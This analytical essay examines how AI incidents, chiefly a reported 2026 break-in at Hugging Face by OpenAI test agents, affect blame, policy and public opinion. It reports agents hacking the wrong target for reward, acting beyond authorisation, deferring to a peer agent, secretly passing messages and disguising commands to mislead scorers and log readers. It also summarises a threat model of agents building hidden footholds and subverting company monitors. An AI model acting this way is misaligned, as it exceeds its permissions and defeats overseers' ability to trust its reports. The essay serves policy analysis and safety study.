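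Perrigo notes that open models are widely expected, within three to six months, to match the models that carried out the attack, and that recalling every copy of a released model is almost impossible. These models would give better tools to defenders, but also to anyone who wanted to launch such an attack on purpose.

### Amodei's call for government testing

On the day the alliance launched, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Perrigo counts this as part of the fallout from the break-in as well, but the immediate prompt was a dispute over open models. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open-weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that some people had accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open models to protect its own business, and Amodei wrote a post to deny it. In the same post, he asked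 for two measures that don't have much to do with an escape from a test: tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on companies that train their models on the outputs of better ones.

In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei worries most about misuse, especially in biology, where an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence takes years. Testing models before release is a sensible response to that risk, but it would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened during testing and mostly involved a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A rule for such incidents would have to cover how companies run models internally, and most of that summer's proposals did not.

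### Outside assessors and the Manchester Compact

After the break-in, OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, work on its premises for six days and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done, including their written reasoning. OpenAI did not pay them. It limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour during one week in July, and the investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in reached or whether the company's repairs were adequate. METR afterwards asked that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

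Both leading companies then gave outsiders more regular access. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential material and ask for delays. These arrangements resemble what METR had asked for after the break-in, and the August investigation was an obvious precedent, but the companies might have agreed to them anyway. The arrangements remain voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could presumably end them.

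Britain's proposal is less closely tied to the incidents. On November 30 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents, and Britain plans to pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. Burnham argued for it by warning that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. He could have made that argument without the year's break-ins, though they make the disclosure part easier to defend. A parliamentary committee had already called for a British AI bill in September, and Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

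### Whether any developer slowed down

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and the developer rewards successful behaviour. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26.

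On August 7 OpenAI also slowed the release of a model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading lab committed to slowing a model's release because of the model's hacking ability. Six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause if its models became too capable for it to control.

The break-in only partly explains the slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes it both to the break-in, in which Astra was not involved, and to early evidence that Astra might cross the "critical" threshold for hacking in OpenAI's own safety rules. OpenAI might have delayed Astra on that evidence alone. The immediate restrictions on research clusters are much easier to attribute to the break-in, because OpenAI imposed them more than two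 weeks before it reached its judgement about Astra.

The delay was short. By October, members of the public were using GPT-6 Astra, including an engineer who decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals with it, the news agency AFP reported. Other effects may last longer. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing, and it estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power that monitored runs use. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert, they are supposed to pause the activity. In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes testing safer without slowing the development of better models.

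Toner called OpenAI's pause a positive sign and argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says, however, that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will give themselves enough time. The risk arises because each company designs its own slowdown and can end it when it likes.

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Despite the timing, it may not have been a response to the break-in, since the letter, as thezvi reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, opens with the prospect that companies may soon automate AI research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped to shape the wording,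 according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories acknowledge that any lab would lose too much by stopping alone. OpenAI's two-week pause doesn't contradict them, because nobody expected the company to lose its lead in so short a time.

### A wake-up call, a lapse or an overreaction

One argument that the break-in's importance was overstated is that OpenAI had told the models to hack. The test prompted them to attempt advanced attacks, with their usual refusals turned down, and they attacked the wrong target to get a better score. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to earn its reward, and compares it to a well-known program that played a boat-racing game by circling to collect the same points repeatedly and never finished the race. A commenter on one of the investigators' essays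 wondered whether "rogue agency" was the wrong description for a system that was just trying very hard to complete its task. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message boards as the work of several "civilizations", critics objected that this took attention away from OpenAI's responsibility, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The Fortune writer accepted the point about responsibility but defended the description because it helps non-experts understand.

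The sceptics are right about the motive, and it should make people careful with words like "takeover". The limited damage is less reassuring, because it was largely a result of the agents looking for information about a test. They had administrator-level access on several Hugging Face clusters and could have done much more damage with a different aim. They also weren't simply confused about where they were. In its reasoning, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against the goal of solving the task. Another dropped its objections when a fellow agent, with no authority to do so, told it to go ahead.

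A second group sees the break-in as a preventable security lapse. Delangue compared the system to a dishwasher, which people trust to run by itself but which leaks if someone loads it wrongly, and said that engineers can make mistakes. OpenAI's report contains plenty of evidence for this view. The company was not running its monitors on these tests, and it believes its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. The test itself also made trouble more likely, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks and the agents had no good way to give up. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board during the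 incident.

Still, the lapse does less to explain why the agents needed stopping than why nobody stopped them. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment and secretly pass messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the probing. Stronger containment would not change what the model learned. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents grow more capable. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* likewise criticizes OpenAI's report for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. The company's confidence in its monitors also rests on its own analysis, because the outside investigators had agreed not to assess the safeguards.

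Ajeya Cotra, one of those investigators, holds the most alarmed of the informed views. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five assumptions that the investigation overturned, beginning with the scale of the incident. Six months earlier, the typical known case of misbehavior was a single agent editing a test to make it pass. Cotra writes that, compared with those cases, the July incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". No scale exists for measuring this, so the figure is best read as an expression of how shocked a well-informed person was.

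Cotra argues that another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a hidden foothold inside an AI company, and expects the best agents to be capable of this by the end of February 2027. From there they might compromise the company's monitoring and draw newer models into the group. Agents could have this ability without using it. But the investigators found agents practising one of the necessary skills. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while it ran another. These were small trials, easy to spot and meant for the program that scored the test. The same trick would mislead a person reading the logs, which is why Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear as this one.

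## Who gets blamed when the cause is unclear

The break-in at Hugging Face was unusually easy to attribute, because OpenAI named its own models as the attacker five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. After another incident, the attacker could remain unidentified for years, or an early attribution could turn out to be wrong.

Suppose patients die when a hospital's computers go down for a day, and it emerges that an AI agent sent the shutdown commands. If people conclude that the agent acted on its own, they may ask for limits on building such agents. If they think a criminal gang was directing it, they will want arrests and perhaps better safeguards on the model. If they think the company that sold the agent was careless, they will want a fine or a lawsuit. If they blame a faulty update that gave the agent the wrong permissions, the hospital will install a fix and most people will forget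 the incident. The death toll is the same in each case, but only the belief that the agent acted on its own leads directly to restraint.

### Stone's causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone gave the standard account of this process in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). Stone argues that a bad condition becomes a public problem only when people stop seeing it as accident or fate and start seeing it as "caused by human actions and amenable to human intervention". A causal story is an account of who or what caused the harm, and so of who should pay and who can be trusted to fix it. People with a stake in the answer promote rival stories, and Stone doesn't assume that the true one wins.

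*Developing Causal Stories*, part of an open textbook on public administration, explains Stone's four kinds of causal story. An accidental story attributes the harm to fate or luck, as after a hurricane. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly caused the harm, as when cigarette makers kept selling after seeing the evidence against their product. An inadvertent story is about the side effects of a well-meant policy, such as a school testing law that led teachers to neglect art and history. A mechanical story involves things with no will of their own that people have "designed, programmed, or trained" to produce a certain result.

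A misaligned AI system doesn't fit any of these stories well. In the mechanical story, the machine produces what its makers wanted, which a misaligned system doesn't do, even though people trained it. The inadvertent story fits better, with the AI company as the well-meaning party, but it makes the harm a side effect, and the usual remedy for a side effect is to adjust the product and carry on. People who worry about loss of control need a story that includes a machine with aims of its own, which many listeners know only from films.

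Officials can also shift the blame from one kind of cause to another. In 2018 Hawaii sent residents and tourists a false alert about an incoming ballistic missile. A person had made the mistake, but officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the delay in correcting it.

The evidence often can't settle which story about the cause is right. Kiel and Nownes, in *Political Language, Causal Stories, and Pesticide Regulation* (1994), recall that the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette industry's lobbying arm, responded to the statistics on smoking and lung cancer by suggesting that smokers were risk-takers who also did other things that might cause cancer. They argue that industries put more effort into such stories once outsiders start contesting an issue in public. No citizens' group or union took part in the 1947 House hearings on pesticide law, but the list for the 1987 hearings includes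 17 citizen and labour interests. By then pesticide makers were working hard on their public language, after hardly concerning themselves with it before. AI companies have probably reached the same stage.

### A pandemic made with AI help

Suppose a new virus kills several million people, and a small group made it with the help of an AI model. Investigators would first have to show that the virus came from a laboratory. Scientists still disagree about whether the COVID-19 virus did, and nobody has settled where the 1918 influenza began. Investigators would then have to work out whether the release was deliberate and find the people responsible.

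Investigators could ask about AI only after that, and they would have to show both that the group used a model and that it needed one. Since more than a billion people use AI, a suspect's account might well contain questions about biology. The company that made the model could reply that the same information was in a textbook. To answer that, investigators would need to know what the group could have done without help, which no record shows directly.

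Epidemiologists' usual methods trace how a disease spreads, so they don't help much in determining whether someone used AI to design a virus. A virus designed with AI might look no different from one designed without it, or from a natural one. The case for blaming AI would therefore depend on records, most of them privately held.

| Record | Who holds it | Why it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a model on a company's servers | The AI company | The company may have deleted them, or may prefer to hide the misuse |
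| Alerts from the company's safeguards | The AI company | Safeguards too weak to stop the group may also have been too weak to notice it |
| Use of a downloaded open-weight model | The attackers | No company ever sees it, and the attackers can wipe the computer |
| Orders for DNA and laboratory equipment | The suppliers | They show what the group bought, but not how it worked out what to buy |

Under their current data policies, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have deleted the conversations before anyone looked for them, unless the company's systems had already classified them as dangerous. Attackers could also spread their questions over several accounts and companies, so that no single log looked alarming.

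A competent attacker would avoid closely monitored models. The attackers easiest to connect with AI are therefore the careless ones, who are also less likely to start a pandemic. Still, a group that wanted attention might publish an account of how it had made the virus, or police might seize a computer with the evidence still on it. Either would show whether the attacker had used AI much faster than laboratory work would.

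People could in principle act even if the cause stayed uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument about COVID-19 in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks and gain-of-function research, which makes viruses deadlier or more contagious. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a remote chance that a leak started the pandemic should have been enough to justify a ban on the riskiest work.

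The expected death toll supports them. Estimates of the excess deaths range from 15 million to 35 million, so a 10% chance that research was responsible amounts to at least 1.5 million expected deaths. Yet in August 2025 such research was continuing largely unhindered around the world, although the US government was moving to stop funding it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the politicized argument over the origin may have made a ban harder to get. A pandemic that AI might have helped cause could easily lead to the same kind of argument.

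### An attack on infrastructure during a conflict

After a cyberattack, investigators would find it easier to show that the attackers used AI than that the attack would have failed without it. Capable AI agents are now so widespread that serious attackers can be expected to use them, but attackers managed without them in the past. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. The operator suspended the pipeline and paid a $4.4 million ransom while drivers queued for petrol.

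Suppose a cyberattack cuts the power to several American cities in January, during a confrontation with China over Taiwan, and AI agents did nine-tenths of the work. The public first wants to know who did it, and the government names China, partly on the basis of secret evidence. People want retaliation and stronger defences, and a senator who says the underlying problem is the pace of AI development seems to be changing the subject. If the agents ran on a Chinese model, a proposal to slow down American companies may even look like surrender.

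People can blame the foreign government without lying, because it did order the attack. But that explanation draws attention away from what made the attack so easy. The power companies would also rather blame a hostile state than software that anyone can download.

People might not blame AI for an attack even if the attackers had lost control of their AI agents. For example, the Chinese military might tell its agents only to map the American power grid, and the agents might shut it down on their own initiative. That would be a strong warning shot. But if China said it hadn't ordered the shutdown, the claim would sound like an excuse, and American investigators couldn't check it without China's logs.

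If a few amateurs blacked out a city in peacetime, investigators and reporters would immediately ask how they had done it, and AI would be the obvious answer. The same blackout could therefore be a much better warning about AI if it came from a weaker attacker. Even then, people might be slow to reach a conclusion. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and weeks later nobody had confirmed what part AI had played, if any.

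Even when people can see that a machine caused the harm, they may not blame the company that developed its AI. If armed police robots injured a crowd of protesters, many people would reasonably blame the police department that sent them or the firm that built them, but might overlook the company whose AI had made such robots practical.

### What two real operations showed

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude Code model to run much of a spying campaign. According to SecureWorld's news report *Anthropic* (2025), the model automated 80–90% of the operation, from scouting the targets to preparing stolen data for removal. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology and chemical companies, financial firms and government bodies. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that a group sponsored by the Chinese state was behind the campaign.

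AI did nearly all the work in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, but most of the blame did not fall on it. SecureWorld's headline described China-linked hackers using AI as a tool, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) also treats the case as misuse. That reading is right, since people chose the targets and manipulated the model into helping. But as a result, the case directed public attention towards China and better monitoring, and Anthropic used it to argue that defenders need such models too.

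In another breach, in 2025 and 2026, attackers got into nine Mexican government agencies and took large amounts of private data. Investigators found signs of AI without a disclosure from its developer. The attackers had changed their code so quickly that AI agents must have been writing it, but investigators could not tell from the speed who was giving the orders.

In both cases, investigators established that AI had done much of the work, something they might never be able to do after a pandemic. But people had directed the AI each time, so even an accurate account gave the public little reason to worry about misalignment.

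### Who answers for AI incidents

Since 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged news reports that contain a response from the AI system's developer or deployer (the organization or person that put the system to use). Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) used these tags in *From Incidents to Insights* to study who takes responsibility. They sorted all 962 incidents in the database by who was harmed and by whether the developer and the deployer were known. They then read 638 reports on the 48 incidents with at least one tagged response.

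Only five of the 163 tagged reports contained an official statement that the company had volunteered, which was what the editors were looking for. The rest recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners and legislators, or companies' replies to journalists and regulators, in which they often blamed someone else. When critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-written articles under the names of invented authors, its publisher said that a supplier had promised that humans wrote them. The developer of a sepsis prediction system that made far more errors in a hospital than advertised pointed out that its customers could adjust the model.

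A known culprit did not make a response more likely. The same organization had built and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9.4% of all incidents but in 29% of those with a response. Most cases with no known culprit involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos).

One of these cases led to proposals for new laws. In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude images of some of its female students were going around. Police had no images to examine and couldn't trace who had made them. But parents organized, and a 14-year-old victim and her mother lobbied in Washington. New Jersey promised legislation, and a Democrat and a Republican reintroduced a bill in Congress. Richards and colleagues think the reaction was so strong partly because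 the victims had nobody to hold to account.

This is some evidence against the idea that a warning shot needs a known culprit, but 29% of 48 is only about 14 incidents. The database also relies on English-language news and a handful of very active contributors, and Richards and colleagues don't claim that it represents AI incidents in general. In Westfield, most people agreed that someone had used an AI tool to abuse girls, even though nobody knew who had made the images. After a pandemic, people might not even agree on what kind of cause was involved.

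The study also suggests that the victim's identity matters. When its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, Microsoft published a blog post about what it would learn, but when one of its AI systems harmed another organization, it opened a formal inquiry within a month. If that pattern is general, it helped that the victim in July 2026 was a well-known company that could investigate and publicize the attack.

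Repeated accidents can change who gets the blame. People have usually blamed the driver when a car in self-driving mode crashes, even if the driver had little control. But after several Teslas on Autopilot had run into parked emergency vehicles, some journalists began to ask why Tesla was allowed to sell an unfinished system. A string of similar crashes is harder to attribute to driver inattention alone than a single crash is.

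### Whether anyone can find out what went wrong

Investigators can take a crashed aircraft apart, and the US aviation authority investigates so thoroughly that fatal accidents occur less than once in twenty million flight hours. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of Apollo 1 to argue that nobody can investigate an AI model this way, because developers grow it through training and don't design its parts. They also give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after well-publicized cases in which users had become psychotic or killed themselves, and no one had worked out what was going wrong inside the models.

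An unclear cause makes it harder to blame the machine. Alarming behavior from a model nearly always has a possible innocent explanation, such as a badly written instruction or role-play, and investigators can't rule it out by inspecting the model. Anthropic changed its mind about what its models had believed during their break-ins, which shows how uncertain such judgements are, even for the company that has all the data.

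People can usually assign blame without knowing exactly how an AI system reached its decision. In July, OpenAI could not read its agents' internal reasoning, but it traced part of their behaviour to a training run that had rewarded some of it. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Carl Macrae of the first crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, many of them organizational or cultural. He could do this because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings. Most AI incidents have no such regulator, so part of the difficulty in assigning blame comes from missing institutions, which governments could create.

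Better investigations might still favour some explanations over others, because investigators can document that a company ignored an alert or left its monitors off, but not yet that a model was pursuing an aim of its own. If both are true, they will probably write much more in the official report about the company's negligence than about the model's aim.

### Warnings as publicity

A developer's own account is often the best evidence of what happened, but the developer also has products to sell. Reporting that a model can attack 30 organizations also publicizes how powerful it is. A company that calls for regulation may hope the rules will hurt its competitors, as critics said of Anthropic in July's dispute over open models.

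The same suspicion falls on people who leave these companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI capable of improving itself could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Stauffer (2026) noted in the headline of *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, a post on the conservative website Legal Insurrection, that such warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. Coxon seems unlikely to have been promoting Anthropic, having left after six weeks and accused both it and OpenAI, a previous employer, of recklessness. But few readers will check such details, and general distrust of the industry can make any warning from inside it look like part of a campaign.

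The people who most dislike AI companies may be the most willing to support restraint after a warning shot, but they also have the most reason to distrust those companies' warnings. A company can't easily escape this suspicion by staying silent about an incident, because if the incident comes out later, the company will seem to have been hiding something.

A company's warning is more believable when someone with different interests confirms it. Hugging Face reported the July break-in before it knew whose models were responsible, so it could hardly have been trying to advertise OpenAI's. An admission is also more believable when it sets the company back, and OpenAI followed its own by pausing some of its training for two weeks. The 2025 spying campaign was easier to dismiss because much of the evidence was in Anthropic's own logs. An honest warning can still be good publicity, so the publicity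 doesn't prove that the warning is false.

### When imprecise blame is enough

The public can demand a change without a complete explanation of what went wrong. In September 2020 a Twitter user tested how the site cropped photographs by posting two tall images with Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. The algorithm kept McConnell and cut out Obama both times. Other users repeated the test with different faces and with characters from *The Simpsons*. Twitter soon dropped the algorithm and said it had been wrong to let any algorithm decide how to crop photographs.

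Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, argues that users' simple claim that the algorithm itself was racist spread easily and strengthened the case for removing it, though the full explanation would have involved a more complicated mix of people and technology. So attribution may only need to be convincing, and people who already distrust AI might accept that it caused a disaster well before investigators could prove it.

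The Twitter example also shows the limits of this. Anyone could repeat the test in a minute, which isn't possible with a pandemic. Twitter also lost very little by dropping a cropping tool, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would fight a weak accusation much harder. If investigators later showed that AI had not been responsible, the people who had blamed it would lose credibility, and the public might be slower to believe the next warning.

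Blaming people who misuse AI could also lead to limits on AI companies. If a terrorist made a virus with a model's help, governments could forbid companies to release models that give such help, though Yudkowsky and Soares fear that the companies would treat a terrorist's use of AI as a reason to hurry. Amodei's call for compulsory testing rests largely on the fear that terrorists could use AI in this way, and he runs one of the companies that would have to comply. The bill that the Westfield case revived would mainly have punished people who share fake images, but it would also have required AI tools to label what they generate.

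Rules against misuse mostly concern who can use a model and what it will help them do. A company could obey them by guarding its models well while it trained more capable ones. A ban on releasing any model with inadequate safeguards would do more to slow development, because companies expect sales to pay for much of their training. It would affect open-weight models most, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading companies' models, so if the public blamed misuse, the resulting rules might restrain trailing developers more than leading ones.

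## Whether an incident changes public opinion and makes people act

People can blame AI for an incident and still do nothing about it. Before they act, the incident may have to change their opinion of AI and how important they consider the issue relative to others (its salience). Even if both change, people still have to decide to protest, give money or vote differently. Pollsters mostly measure opinion, which is the easiest of the three to ask about. In the United States, opinion also needed to change the least in 2026, because most people already wanted AI to slow down.

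### Many people fear AI, but few make it a priority

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that the online magazine The Argument ran between May 29 and June 3. Of those voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction was likely and did not list AI.

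By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought AI would probably cause human extinction and made AI a priority. That is roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat AI as a political priority.

Some of the people who told pollsters that extinction is likely may not have meant it, since saying so has no consequences for them. The answers also vary a lot with the question. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026), from the same week, reports that 22% of Americans agreed with Yudkowsky that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, and 50% disagreed. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September,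 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could truthfully say that, so the 73% figure doesn't show how many people expect a catastrophe.

AI also competes for attention with problems that people notice every week. In YouGov's US poll, 32% named inflation as their most important issue, 15% named jobs and the economy, and 10% named health care. AI ranks low outside the US too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) draws on surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The paper argues that when voters aren't watching an issue, officials and lobbyists mostly decide it.

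Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will seem theoretical to people until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. Jain compares this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. Before it was overturned, polls showed that overturning it was unpopular, but not how much doing so would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. If AI works the same way, polls taken before a disaster will underestimate the reaction to it.

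This is a good reason not to treat the 6% as permanent. But the abortion ruling changed the law where many people lived and gave them a party to vote against. The July break-in changed daily life for almost nobody, and the kill switch bill that followed had a sponsor from each party, so voters angry about the break-in had no obvious way to show it.

### Opinion before and after the break-in

Support for restraint was already high in June. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 and published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When they had to choose between a temporary ban and no rules, they preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. And 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, six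 weeks before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill to require one.

The exact numbers depend on how the institute framed the choices. For example, 57% supported banning a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did if the alternative had safeguards. Still, pollsters with no such agenda found a similar mood. The Pew Research Center asks Americans every year whether the growing use of AI makes them more concerned or more excited. In late June, 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

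So the break-in had limited room to change minds. Measuring whether it did requires asking similar people the same question before and after, and few pollsters did that. In late July, YouGov (2026) repeated its question from eight weeks earlier about whether AI was advancing too quickly, apparently in the same words. The Quinnipiac poll in September repeated a question from March about the harm and good AI does in people's daily lives. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) covers a question about AI's effect on society that Reuters and the pollster Ipsos have asked since March.

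| Pollster | Opinion | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 65% (May 29–June 1) | 63% (July 25–27) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| Reuters and Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September 17–20) |

YouGov's two polls give the best test of the effect of the break-in alone. OpenAI had admitted responsibility on July 21, so people had had at least four days to hear about it by the second poll, and the later events that make its effect harder to isolate had not yet happened. The share who thought AI was moving too quickly did not rise. A change of less than about five points could be chance given the margins of error, so the polls may have missed a small effect. Detecting a rise of two points would have taken about 9,000 people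 per poll, nearly six times as many as YouGov asked, but people who hope for a warning shot usually have a larger change in mind.

YouGov polls a panel that anyone can join. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) excludes such polls because they can badly misrepresent the public. One appeared to show that a fifth of young American adults consider the Holocaust a myth, but when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. This is a good reason not to trust the 63% as an estimate of public opinion at one point in time. It matters less for measuring change, because a constant bias affects both polls equally.

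Comparing answers to different questions can be misleading. In early May, 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast, according to YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* (2026). The lower July figure of 63% doesn't show that the break-in calmed people down, because the May poll apparently had no "not sure" option. Its answers add up to 100%, whereas about one in ten people gave no opinion in July. Some people who were unsure in May probably chose "too fast".

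Other polls about the pace of AI give similar figures, though their wording differs. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63% in February. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% from an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. The October figure is so close to February's that the summer's incidents probably did not transform public opinion about the pace of AI.

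All five surveys in Roser's comparison, published in November, show more Americans negative than positive about AI. But the comparison can't show whether OpenAI's admission changed public opinion, because four of the surveys finished by July 19, two days before the admission.

### What had moved opinion earlier

Public opinion about AI can shift a lot without a disaster. In Pew's yearly question, the share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known and millions of people could try the technology. That was the largest change in the series, and the share has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

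Americans' views of AI were already worsening before July, but more slowly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026, returning to about its 2023 level. If that trend of eight points a year continued, a poll taken six months later would show a four-point rise even if no model had left its test environment.

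Young adults' views changed most. In the Gallup survey, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 36% to 47% in a year. Pew found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Fear for their jobs is a more likely reason for the change than fear of losing control of AI, though the surveys don't prove that job worries caused it.

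### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Public attention to AI risk surged in September when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported. Evan Hubinger, who by then led Anthropic's alignment science work, personally estimated the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. At the time, developers were still disclosing break-ins by their models, and complaints in the midterm campaign included the noise and other local effects of data centres.

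A poll from late September can't isolate the effect of the break-in, because by then people had been hearing about rogue agents for two months and about extinction for a couple of weeks. In the Reuters poll, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, but Reuters gives no earlier figure for comparison.

Coxon's warning may have moved people more than the break-in did. The YouGov figure did not change just after the break-in, while the Reuters figure rose three points in the month of the resignation. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of September 18–21, describes a rapid rise in concern. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry in Britain after a week of warnings about AI.

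A resignation is also easier to understand than the break-in. To be alarmed by the break-in, a person has to know roughly what a test environment is and why it is strange for a model to leave one. Anyone can understand that somebody quit a job at a leading company because they were afraid of what it was making. Giving up a good salary also makes that person's warning more convincing.

But the evidence is thin. The three-point rise is smaller than the roughly four points that chance could produce between two polls of that size. The September poll (Economist/YouGov, 2026) interviewed registered voters, while the July poll covered adult citizens, which could explain part of any difference. The Quinnipiac figure didn't rise between March and September, a period that includes both the break-in and the resignation. The break-in could also have had a delayed effect, since many of the worst details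 came out in August. Most likely, the break-in and the resignation reinforced each other, because Coxon's warning would have sounded more like science fiction if AI agents had not just broken into a real company.

The year's events have not made autonomous AI the public's main fear either. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same month that most Americans also worry about models acting on their own to hurt people, and want to slow AI development but not stop it. People with these views might respond to a loss of control by asking for protection against misuse.

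Concern may also be turning partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%. The parties remain close on policy. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted the off switch. If that agreement broke down, an incident might alarm one party and leave the other suspicious of the alarm.

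### How long alarm lasts

The economist Anthony Downs argued in "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972) that public attention to a problem tends to go through a cycle. At first only specialists care, even though the problem is already bad. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can fix the problem quickly. Later they realize how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the problem's causes. Some get discouraged, some get bored, and some find the problem too unpleasant to think about. Another issue then replaces it. The old one still gets occasional attention, and the agencies and programmes set up during the alarm often survive.

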